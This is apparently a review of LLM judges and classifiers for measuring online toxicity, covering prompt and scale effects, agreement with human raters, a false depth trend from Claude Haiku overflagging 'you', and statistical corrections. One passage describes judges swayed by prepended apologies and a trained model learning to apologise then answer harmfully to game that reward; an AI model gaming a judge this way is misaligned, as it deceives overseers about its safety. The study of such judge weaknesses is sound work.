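Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every combination of model, prompt and scale, so they could measure how much changing only one of these shifted a judge's average rating.

| What changes | Average shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Rating scale, without −3 to 3 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Prompt | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Model | 0.15 | 0.53 |
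| Anything (any two judges) | 0.22 | 1.08 |

The largest shift comes mainly from the scale that runs from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect the models treat its midpoint, 0, as "neutral". If a model gives a harmless sentence a 0, the conversion turns it into a 4, "moderately toxic", which is three points too high. The judges' ratings on this scale were 0.31 too high on average, which would happen if they made that mistake on about one sentence in ten. The long prompt, which explains every point on the scale, reduced the problem. The choice among the other three scales mattered much less.

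Each model also had its own tendency to rate too high or too low. Six models came first under at least one combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came first four times and ninth twice. A ranking of judges from a single prompt can therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the models.

A shift of 0.2 points hardly matters for deciding whether a sentence is hateful, but it could account for the whole difference between an average toxicity of 1.6 for a chatbot in one paper and 1.8 for its rival in another paper that used a different judge. Using one judge for both chatbots removes any error that is the same for all texts, but not errors that depend on wording, such as a tendency to overrate comments containing "you".

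Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining judges built on different models. Averages of three such judges had about 35% less bias than single judges, and adding more judges brought little further benefit. They also recommend minimal prompts as a general rule, but in their own toxicity results the long prompt reduced the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50.

### Judges that agree with one another

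The 120 judges agreed with one another, at an alpha of 0.96, more than they agreed with people. They may share the same mistakes, so their high agreement does not show that they are reliable.

The two kinds of alpha give a rough estimate of how much error the judges share, on the same assumptions as before. Averaged over the three prompts, the judges' alpha against people was about 0.92. This implies a squared gap between a judge and the human average of about 0.16, in units of the variance of the ratings. Noise in the human average accounts for about 0.03 of it, which leaves 0.13 as the judge's error. The squared gap between two judges is only about 0.08, or 0.04 from each. The other 0.09, roughly two thirds of a judge's squared error, must be common to all of them, so averaging more judges won't remove it.

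Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found a much wider gap. They asked 12 language models which of two replies to a hateful message was better, and compared the answers with experts' ratings. When the models judged how coherent the replies' arguments were, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the open model OLMo 2 32B agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. Neither agreed with the experts at more than 0.21, so agreement between models may not show that they judge as experts do.

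The models in that study are older than the ones Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, and judging an argument is harder than recognising an insult. Half of the experts' comparisons were ties, which are difficult to predict. The result still shows how misleading agreement between models can be, but not that LLM judges of toxicity are this far from people. According to an analysis that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that use an LLM judge explicitly check it against people.

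### Choosing the safer of two replies

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two models' replies instead of rating each one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 as judges on 2,303 pairs of chatbot replies to risky requests. Trained safety annotators had chosen the safer reply in each pair or, if the two were very similar, declared a tie. The judges had the same three options.

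The judges' answers matched the human verdict in 62% to 71% of cases. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse, where the judges did best, so the overall figures are a poor measure of agreement on toxicity. The judges matched people on 64% to 70% of the 428 toxicity pairs.

Some disagreement is inevitable when two replies are almost equally safe, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other about toxicity. For child sexual abuse, they report that the annotators agreed on 97% of pairs and the best single judge matched them on 78%. In that area at least, disagreement among the annotators explains little of the judges' shortfall.

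The study offers some evidence that better models judge more as people do. The larger model did better than the smaller one in Meta's Llama family (71% against 66%), Anthropic's Claude family (70% against 66%) and Mistral's (68% against 65%). But Cohere's two models tied at 62%, and GPT-4o mini, at 69%, did slightly better than both larger models in its family. Alali and colleagues also found that, when comparing replies, larger models usually agreed with experts more than smaller ones from the same family did, though agreement stayed low.

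Superficial cues still affected the verdicts of judges that agreed with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this") in front of a reply, then asked the judges to compare the versions with and without it. The right answer was a tie, since the harmful content was the same. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time. When the researchers added apologies to one of two competing models' replies, that model's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the replies shifted win rates by up to 29 points.

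Cohere's Command R Plus was hardly affected by apologies, although it was among the worst at matching human verdicts. Measuring only agreement with people would therefore not show how easily apologies sway a judge. This would matter most to a developer who used the judge's verdicts as a reward, because the model being trained could learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway. Newer judges may be harder to sway, but they would have to be given the same test.

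### Other languages and other raters

Current models do much worse when the task is to predict local opinion in many languages. The best evidence comes from *RTP-LX*, in which de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models in 28 languages on prompts and replies that native speakers had translated and labelled. The models' accuracy was acceptable, but that means little because most of the texts are toxic. Their agreement with human judges on overall toxicity was low, and they had particular trouble with microaggressions and other subtle harm that depends on context.

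Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, repeated the exercise with newer systems in 38 locales, meaning a language as people use it in a particular place. The systems were typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer that an application allows. Three local raters had labelled each text, and the middle of their ratings counted as correct. Šuppa and Kopčan compared each model with a constant guess that gives every toxicity level the share it has in that locale:

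skill = 1 − (model's squared error / constant guess's squared error)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and one no better than a guess made without reading the text has a skill of 0. The ten hosted models ranged from −0.568 to 0.071. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored −0.018, so it did about as well as the guess. The best model, Cloudflare's Clef-flash, had only 7% less squared error than the guess. The general-purpose model from which Cloudflare built it scored −0.562, so training a model to give sensible probabilities evidently helps a great deal.

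The test is severe because the middle rating of three people is a noisy target and the measure gives no credit for near misses. A model that predicts "4" when the label is "5" scores as badly as one that predicts "1". When Šuppa and Kopčan took the order of the levels into account, GPT-6 Luna rose from fifth place to second. The study shows that the newer models are far from matching local raters, but it can't show whether they improve on Perspective, which it didn't test.

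It also shows that the choice of human raters matters. Local raters' toxicity label differed from the English one in 54% of cases, although the text was a translation of the same original. Some of those differences are noise, and some arise because a translation can be milder or harsher than its source. Still, no scorer that gives a text the same rating in every language could match all of these raters. Models aren't consistent across languages either. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models on a range of evaluation tasks in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3 between a model's verdicts in different languages.

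Language models do much better on simpler tests. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, for example, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was at least 93%. Each sentence in those tests has one intended answer, whereas the RTP-LX raters scored each text on a scale.

In several smaller comparisons, LLM judges matched human judgement better than older classifiers did, though not always by much. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tested ways of rewriting toxic text politely in nine languages. Only in Chinese did a trained toxicity classifier match human ratings better than all the LLM judges, and it correlated poorly with human ratings in the other languages. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), which used labels from young people, reports an accuracy of 44% for Perspective and over 50% for most language models, though random guessing between the two possible labels would also reach 50%. Telling the models more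 about the situation improved their accuracy, but Perspective cannot use such information.

A smaller model with the right training can match an LLM judge. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective's accuracy on human-labelled toxicity was no better than chance, but smaller classifiers trained on the study's labels did slightly better than the prompted language models. Some of the apparent progress from Perspective to LLM judges may therefore come from using a definition of toxicity closer to the raters' rather than from greater ability.

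### Guard models and moderation endpoints

Developers have also built language models specifically to detect harmful text. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of the prompt, so whoever writes the policy defines what counts as harmful. Anyone can download these models and keep an exact copy, which prevents the silent changes that affected Perspective's scores. Reproducing a result also requires the policy, however, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that researchers track prompts no more carefully than providers tracked models. They want every study that uses an LLM judge to disclose its prompt and settings.

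OpenAI's Moderation API is closer to Perspective. It is free, runs on OpenAI's computers and applies OpenAI's own policy. Its 13 categories include hate, violence and self-harm, but not toxicity. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the current version builds on GPT-4o and that its scores reflect how likely a text is to belong to a category.

OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", and it warns that it plans continuous upgrades and that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues object that users can reach the service only through that name. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also names a dated version from September 2024. Researchers who use the dated version can report which model they used, but OpenAI could still withdraw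 it, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective.

### How far agreement has risen

LLM judges improve most clearly on Perspective when predicting the average severity rating that ordinary adults give to short, self-contained English sentences. Their typical error on this task is about a third smaller than Perspective's. Some of that difference comes from converting Perspective's probabilities into ratings, but how much is unknown without a comparison of rankings. The conversion doesn't affect the judges' own result, which is that they predict the average rating as well as three to five human raters do. That is good enough for many uses.

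The gap between large language models and human judges remains wide for local raters in dozens of languages and for experts choosing between two replies, and neither study included Perspective as a baseline. None of these studies tested whether agreement rises on real conversations when a judge can read the earlier messages. LLM judges, unlike Perspective, can take those messages as input. Testing whether this helps would require a large sample of ordinary comments scored by both the old and the new models, with enough raters per comment to separate disagreement from error.

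## How better agreement can still produce a wrong finding

A scorer can agree with people about most comments and still lead a researcher to a conclusion that people's labels would not support. Studies of online discourse rarely need the right label for every comment, because they compare groups of comments, such as early replies with late ones. If a scorer errs equally often in both groups, the difference between them only looks smaller. If its errors are structured, meaning that they are more frequent in one group than the other, they can create a difference that people's labels do not show.

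Perspective's labels have led to a wrong finding despite agreeing well with human labels. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used Perspective to label 448,000 news comments that already had human labels. Its accuracy was 92% and its F1 score was 0.79. The researchers tested whether toxicity was related to the number of likes a comment received, taking into account whether the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Using Perspective's labels, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but there was no detectable relationship in the human labels. Perspective had wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed an identity. This pattern was weak (a correlation of 0.12), but even a weak pattern can produce a statistically significant result in a sample this large.

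According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a simple regression avoids this problem only if the scorer's average error is zero for every combination of the variables under study. Accuracy, F1 and kappa cannot show whether that holds, because they pool all the comments. Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported similar measures, such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

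### A trend made of false alarms

Several studies, most using Perspective's scores, have linked toxicity to longer and deeper conversations. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested whether large language models would find the same patterns as people. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, most labelled by four crowd raters, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By this measure, 7.6% of the comments were toxic.

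The comment that opens a thread has a reply depth of 0, a direct reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on. Yue and Vance measured how fast toxicity rises or falls with depth, in percentage points per level.

A scorer's errors can create a trend in measured toxicity when the true rate is constant. In one example, there are 1,000 comments at each depth from 0 to 6, and 10% are toxic at every depth. The scorer finds 80% of the toxic comments at each depth. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. It therefore flags 125 comments at depth 0 and 179 at depth 6, although each depth has 100 toxic comments.

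| Reply depth | Toxic comments | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 152 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 99 | 179 |

The scorer's kappa is 0.58, slightly higher than Perspective's in the check by Si and colleagues, but its scores show toxicity rising from 12.5% to 17.9%, or 0.9 points per level, when toxicity does not rise.

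A scorer that agrees less well with people could get the trend right. Suppose it flagged only half of the toxic comments and 8% of the harmless ones at every depth. Its kappa would be just 0.38, but it would flag 12.2% of comments at each depth, correctly showing no trend.

Yue and Vance prove that the error in a trend like this always splits exactly into three parts:

measured trend − human trend = (TPR − FPR − 1) × human trend + *F* + *T*

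The human trend is the trend in the raters' labels. TPR and FPR are the scorer's true- and false-positive rates across the whole collection. *F* comes from false positives that vary with the structure of the conversation, and *T* comes from true positives that do.

If errors are unrelated to depth, *F* and *T* are zero on average, and the measured trend is the human trend multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 8%, a real rise of 2 points per level would appear as 1.44. The measured trend is too small, but it has the right direction as long as the scorer flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones.

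*F* is a sum over all the harmless comments:

*F* = Σ *w* × (flag − FPR)

Here "flag" is 1 if the scorer flagged the comment and 0 if not. The weight *w* is the comment's depth minus the average depth, divided by the sum of squared differences from that average. It is positive for deep replies and negative for shallow ones, so false alarms concentrated in deep replies make *F* positive. *T* is the same sum over the toxic comments, with TPR in place of FPR.

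In the example, the human trend is zero, so there is nothing to shrink. The scorer finds toxic comments equally well at every depth, so *T* is also zero, and *F* accounts for the whole false rise. The false-positive rate rises by one point per level among the 90% of comments that are harmless, which gives a rise of 0.9 points per level across all comments.

In simple trends and comparisons, random errors only shrink a result. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that in a regression with several explanatory variables, random misclassification can also exaggerate an effect.

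### Claude Haiku and the word "you"

Yue and Vance asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same four-level question that the raters had answered. Under the raters' labels, toxicity fell slightly, by 0.12 points per level of reply depth, or 0.6 points between the opening comment and the fifth level of replies. Under Haiku's labels, it rose by 0.93 points per level, or 4.7 points over the same range.

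Haiku found 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If its errors had been random at those rates, its labels would have shown a fall of about 0.06 points per level. The table shows what went wrong, in points per level.

| Scorer | Shrinkage | False positives (*F*) | True positives (*T*) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.06 | +0.94 | +0.04 | +1.05 |
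| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.08 | +1.27 | +0.05 | +1.40 |
| Detoxify | +0.06 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| IMSYPP | +0.05 | −0.69 | −0.05 | −0.68 |
| One rater | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Sonnet labelled only a 5% sample of the articles, and the single rater is compared with the majority of the comment's other raters. Shrinkage is positive because it pulls a falling trend up towards zero. False positives make up about 90% of the error for both Claude models. IMSYPP, a classifier trained on YouTube comments, errs in the opposite direction and exaggerates the fall, because its false positives become rarer with depth.

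Haiku's false alarms varied with depth because they varied with the use of second-person words such as "you" and "your". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The pattern also held among comments of similar length.

Deeper replies address other people more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with such a word 17 percentage points more often than those without. Multiplying that gap by the 38-point increase in comments with second-person words gives about 6.5 extra points of false alarms over roughly six levels, or about one point per level, which is almost exactly the rise Yue and Vance observed. When they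 compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the error in Haiku's trend disappeared (−0.05).

People may say "you" more often when they are arguing, so this comparison cannot show that the word itself was responsible. To test this, Yue and Vance replaced second-person pronouns with third-person ones in all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained them, and had Haiku label both versions. The error in Haiku's trend fell by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. When they compared comments only with others in the same thread, the rewriting removed the error completely. For Sonnet, rewriting removed 73% of the overall error.

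The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic deep replies, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Mechanical edits can produce odd sentences, such as "I bet them're wrong", so the researchers also had Sonnet paraphrase comments in natural English. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the deep replies whose paraphrase kept "you" and 18.1% of those whose paraphrase used the third person.

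These experiments are strong evidence that the pronoun affects Haiku's labels, but weaker evidence that every extra flag is a mistake, because nobody asked people to rate the edited versions. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, which is plainly wrong, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The same edit also removed the toxic label from "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child". Many readers would find that sentence rude, and they might find it less rude when it is about an absent third person.

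When Haiku could also read the comment being answered, the false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the earlier comment could have shown that "you" was part of an ordinary exchange. Editing the pronouns also helped less. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of the error. Haiku was evidently reacting to more than pronouns when it could see the earlier comment.

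### Could the raters have missed something?

Haiku's extra flags would be correct if deep replies contained a mild hostility that crowd workers overlook. This is reasonable, because Yue and Vance cite research showing that direct address is an early sign that a conversation will turn into personal attacks, and their raters saw each comment on its own.

If the raters had noticed this hostility but been outvoted, requiring fewer votes to label a comment toxic should reveal it. Yue and Vance tried every cut-off from 30% to 80% of a comment's raters, and toxicity fell with depth each time. Among non-toxic comments, the share that at least one rater called an insult did not increase with depth either.

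Yue and Vance then looked at comments that no rater had called toxic, insulting or anything similar. Haiku's false-positive rate still rose from 8% for comments with no second-person words to 43% for those with four or more. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because most comments had only four raters. If a fifth of all readers would object to a comment, there is a 41% chance that none of four raters will. They therefore built a statistical model of the raters and estimated that objections the raters missed could explain at most a quarter of the pattern, though the model did not reproduce the raters' votes very well.

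Raters who had seen the earlier comment did not find a rise either. In Xenos and colleagues' labels, which cover 9,903 of the replies, toxicity falls by 0.13 points per level, while in Haiku's results with the same context it rises by 1.92. The raters called only 1.2% of the replies (about 120) toxic, so their trend is imprecise, but the statistical uncertainty is far too small to explain a gap of two points per level.

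The evidence from other forums is useful because different people labelled the comments. One dataset has labels for personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages, and another has labels for abuse on Reddit, including abuse of the person addressed. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku about personal attacks or abuse instead of toxicity, it still wrongly flagged comments with "you" more often than comments without it, by 7.8 points on Wikipedia and 5.4 on Reddit.

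Two measures support the idea that the raters missed some hostility. With each level of reply depth, the share of non-toxic news comments that the platform rejected rose by 0.25 points, and the share that at least one rater called an identity attack rose by 0.12 points. Haiku's false-positive rate rose by 1.02 points per level. Some of what Haiku flagged in deep replies may therefore have been real hostility, but the two measures account for only a small part of the rise.

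Perspective defines toxicity by how readers are likely to react, so hostility that hardly any reader notices would be a different thing to measure. This holds even if all these people share a blind spot for condescension, as a defender of Haiku could argue. More votes from similar raters could not settle whether they do.

### Why a higher kappa did not help

Haiku called 22% of comments toxic, about three times as many as the raters did, which might explain the false rise. To test this, Yue and Vance compared seven language models on the 5% sample, with each flagging about as many comments as the raters had. They asked the Claude models for a rating from 0 to 100 to make this possible. The raters' trend in this sample was −0.16 points per level.

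| Model | Kappa with raters | Error in trend | Error at a fixed number of second-person words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | +0.49 | +0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | +0.39 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.26 | −0.07 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | +0.19 | −0.01 |

Haiku's error fell by two-thirds, but its trend was still in the wrong direction, at +0.23 points per level. Google's Gemma agreed less closely with the raters, but its trend was in the right direction, at −0.22 points per level.

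Of 10,000 comments, the raters would call about 750 toxic. Haiku would find roughly 275 of these and Gemma 234. Haiku would also raise slightly fewer false alarms, about 480 compared with 510. Haiku's kappa is higher because it did better on both counts. But kappa doesn't account for where the errors fall, and Haiku's false alarms were more common in deep replies.

Gemma's result was partly due to luck. Gemma flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 3.6 times as often as those with none, so it had the same fault as Haiku. Its other errors became rarer with depth and cancelled the effect, as the last column of the table shows, but they might not do so on another set of conversations.

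Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, had the highest kappa but also the largest error. Picking the model with the highest kappa would therefore have been a mistake here, but with only seven models and overlapping margins of error, this doesn't show that better models generally distort trends more.

The same thing happened when Yue and Vance tried to improve Haiku's prompt. Adding eight labelled examples raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the error from 1.24 to 1.53 points per level. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the error to 1.50, and letting it reason at length increased the error to 2.07.

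Even a very high kappa leaves the trend uncertain. Yue and Vance calculated the most extreme trends that a scorer could produce if it flagged as many comments as the raters did. The trend could range from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level with a kappa of 0.9, and from −3.02 to +7.12 with a kappa of 0.5.

The range is wide because a few errors concentrated at certain reply depths can outweigh a small trend. At a kappa of 0.9, a scorer would find about 690 of the 760 toxic comments in every 10,000, miss the other 70 and wrongly flag 70 harmless ones. If all the misses were opening comments and all the false alarms were in the deepest replies, toxicity would seem to rise steeply with depth. Measuring agreement separately at each depth would reveal the problem.

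### How often better agreement does help

The bounds describe the worst possible arrangement of errors, which is unlikely to occur by accident. In six of the seven collections that Yue and Vance analysed, scorers with a higher kappa tended to have smaller errors in their trends, with rank correlations between −0.58 and −0.90. Scorers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a trend or produced a significant one that the raters' labels lacked. On the news comments, however, those scorers had trained partly on the same raters' labels, an advantage that a researcher with new data will not have.

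On the news comments, the highest kappa for any language model was 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. Language models used as judges had matched several raters on short, clear sentences. Researchers who also calculated kappa for one human rater would therefore have had a warning that the models did worse than a person on the news comments.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Large Language Model Hacking* that better labels reduce the risk of a wrong finding but don't remove it. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Labels from the smallest models led to the wrong conclusion about half the time, and labels from the best models about 31% of the time.

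That 31% is the average of two error rates. Labels from GPT-4o, the best model tested, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in another 4%. Some tasks had error rates above 50% even though their F1 scores were over 0.93.

The figures probably overstate how much worse the models are than people, because Baumann and colleagues treat one set of human labels as the truth. Many of the errors involved results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where a second team of human coders might also have reached a different conclusion. Yue and Vance measured how often this happens with toxicity labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 comments per sample, a single rater's labels led to a different conclusion about the depth trend than the other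 raters' labels in 15% to 37% of samples, but never to the opposite conclusion. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion than the raters' in 70% to 100% of samples, and to the opposite conclusion in 48% of the largest samples.

### News comments, other forums and Perspective

Yue and Vance's clearest results come from English news comments, and the only commercial language models they tested were Claude models. Haiku also overflagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, Wikipedia and the social network Gab, but less strongly when asked each forum's own question. There its errors mostly weakened existing trends instead of creating new ones. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most messages say "you", second-person words did not change Haiku's false-positive rate.

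Findings about replies can also depend on how many people label each comment. When all the raters' votes were used, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. With one rater per comment, the figure was 1.63, because random disagreement between raters weakens the measured link. Haiku's figure of 1.80 was therefore too low compared with the result from all the raters, but too high compared with the result from one rater per comment.

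Yue and Vance used Detoxify because Perspective had stopped accepting new users, so their study cannot show directly whether earlier findings based on Perspective are wrong. At a threshold that flagged as many comments as the raters had, Detoxify's trend was almost flat, at +0.01 points per level. If Perspective behaves the same way, it would not have created a false rise with depth in these comments. But Detoxify is a separate model, and the version they used was trained only on Wikipedia comments.

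Studies that replace Perspective with a language model are at greater risk. A researcher who expects toxicity to rise with depth and repeats an old study using Haiku will probably find that it does, and will have little reason to suspect the scorer.

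## Correcting scores with a sample of human labels

A researcher who knows how a scorer errs can often correct a total or an average, even though many individual labels stay wrong. This requires human labels for some of the texts, but far fewer than labelling them all. The scorer can therefore be useful without agreeing closely with human raters, as long as it reduces the number of texts they need to label.

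### Correcting a count with known error rates

The simplest correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, starts from the fact that some flags are right and the rest are false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

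Suppose a scorer flags 7% of a collection, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Correcting for these rates gives an estimated prevalence of 2.7%. If the false-positive rate is really 6%, the estimate drops by about half, to 1.4%, because most of the flags are false alarms.

The error rates come from a sample of human labels, so they are uncertain too. If people label 500 harmless texts and the scorer flags 5% of them, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 1.9 points. This uncertainty alone would allow a prevalence anywhere from 0.1% to 5.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling effort to make that interval narrower.

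More human labels help only if the scorer's error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the texts being counted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they differ, using LLM judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's true- and false-positive rates was 0.38 for answers by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Google's Gemma 3. Correcting both models' results with the error rates from one model's answers could reverse their ranking, with a confidence interval that firmly supported the wrong order.

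The same could happen when comparing the toxicity of two chatbots. Suppose 2% of each chatbot's replies are toxic and the scorer detects 80% of them. Its false-positive rate is 5% for the first chatbot and 7% for the second, which mentions minorities more often. The scorer would then flag 6.5% of the first chatbot's replies and 8.5% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first chatbot's error rates gives 2.0% and 4.6%, so the second chatbot would look more than twice as toxic as the first.

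### When old labels still apply to new text

Researchers who follow toxicity over many months can rarely afford new human labels every week, so they usually label one collection and apply what they learn to later ones. This works only if something about the scorer stays the same. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) distinguish two possibilities for what that is.

The error-rate formula assumes that toxic comments keep the same distribution of scores, and so do harmless comments, even when the proportion of toxic comments changes. A different assumption is that comments with a given score stay equally likely to be toxic. For example, if 40% of comments with a score of 0.7 were toxic in August, 40% of such comments are still toxic in December. These assumptions can't both hold for an imperfect scorer when the proportion of toxic comments changes.

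Which assumption is better depends on what causes what. A disease causes symptoms, so a medical test should give sick people the same spread of results whether the disease is rare or common. With online comments, the words cause readers to see a message as toxic, so Wu and Resnick think the second assumption fits better. But that assumption can also fail, even if readers always judge the same words the same way, because a score of 0.7 might mostly indicate friendly swearing on one forum and real insults on another.

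Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong scorer and a weak one. They calibrated each scorer on one set of texts and then estimated prevalence in a second set.

| What really stayed the same | Scorer | True prevalence | Estimate assuming the same spread | Estimate assuming the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Spread of scores | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
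| Meaning of scores | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of scores | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Under the right assumption, even the weak scorer gave accurate estimates. Under the wrong one, estimates were off by at most about seven points with the strong scorer and by up to 65 with the weak one. A better scorer is therefore useful even when a researcher plans to correct its scores, because it limits the error from a wrong assumption.

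Wu and Resnick then used Perspective to track toxicity in comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube during 2022. Five crowd workers labeled each of about 1,150 comments per platform, all from August 2021. On every platform, fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, though the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two. Treating the scores as probabilities therefore made all three platforms look much more toxic than they were.

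In May 2022 Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick had kept their labelled comments, so they could score them again and work out what the new scores meant. Their toxicity estimates hardly changed under the new scorer when they assumed that scores had the same meaning, but fell sharply when they assumed that scores had the same spread. Real toxicity is unlikely to have dropped on three platforms in the same week, so this favours the estimates that assumed the same meaning.

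The choice of assumption mattered far more than sampling error. In late 2022, Twitter was less toxic than Reddit under one assumption and more toxic under the other. Wu and Resnick suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent scorer and preferring the assumption under which the two scorers agree. This test is weak if the scorers share errors, as Perspective and Detoxify probably do. Wu and Resnick also suggest labelling a second sample from a later week, which would test the assumptions directly.

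### How a correction doubled a false trend

Even error rates measured on the right collection can produce a wrong correction, because they are averages over all of its comments. Yue and Vance found that toxicity rose by 0.93 points per level of reply depth in Claude Haiku's labels but fell by 0.12 in the raters' labels. The false rise came from false alarms, which were more frequent in deep replies. The textbook correction divides a trend by the difference between the true- and false-positive rates, which for Haiku was 0.65 − 0.19 = 0.46, so it increased the false rise to 2.02 points per level.

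The division undoes the shrinkage that random errors cause, but here it also enlarged the contribution of false alarms. The correction moved the result further from the result from human labels in 56% of the 441 combinations of scorer, collection and statistic.

Converting each score into a calibrated probability didn't solve the problem either. In simulations with 250 human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 21% of the time. With 8,000 labels, this fell to 5% because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

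### Adding back the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs no assumption about why a scorer errs. People label a random sample of the collection that the researcher wants to measure, and the average error in that sample corrects the scorer's overall average:

estimate = scorer's average over all texts + average of (human label − scorer's label) in the sample

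Suppose a scorer flags 12% of a very large collection. In a random sample of 1,000 texts, people call 5% toxic and the scorer flags 11%. The scorer's rate is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 12% − 6% = 6% toxic.

This works because every text has the same chance of entering the sample. Over many possible samples, the scorer's average error in the sample equals its average error in the whole collection, so the bias cancels out whether the errors come from swear words, identity terms or anything else.

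The quality of the scorer affects only the margin of error. With *n* labelled texts and *N* texts in total, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(var(human label − scorer's label) / *n* + var(scorer's label) / *N*)

The second term is negligible in a very large collection, so the margin depends on how often the scorer and the raters disagree. If the scorer finds 40 of the 50 toxic texts in the sample of 1,000 and wrongly flags 70 others, the margin is 1.7 points. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 5% with a margin of 1.4 points, so using this scorer makes the estimate less precise.

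*PPI++* (2023) avoids the problem by adjusting how much the scorer counts:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (scorer's average over all texts − scorer's average in the sample)

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the scorer. The best weight for this example is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 5.4% with a margin of 1.2 points. Without the scorer, people would have to label about 1,340 texts to reach that margin, so using it saves roughly 340 labels.

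In this kind of study, a more accurate scorer saves many more human labels for the same precision. If it found 45 of the 50 toxic texts and wrongly flagged only five, the original method's margin would be 0.6 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 4,750 texts.

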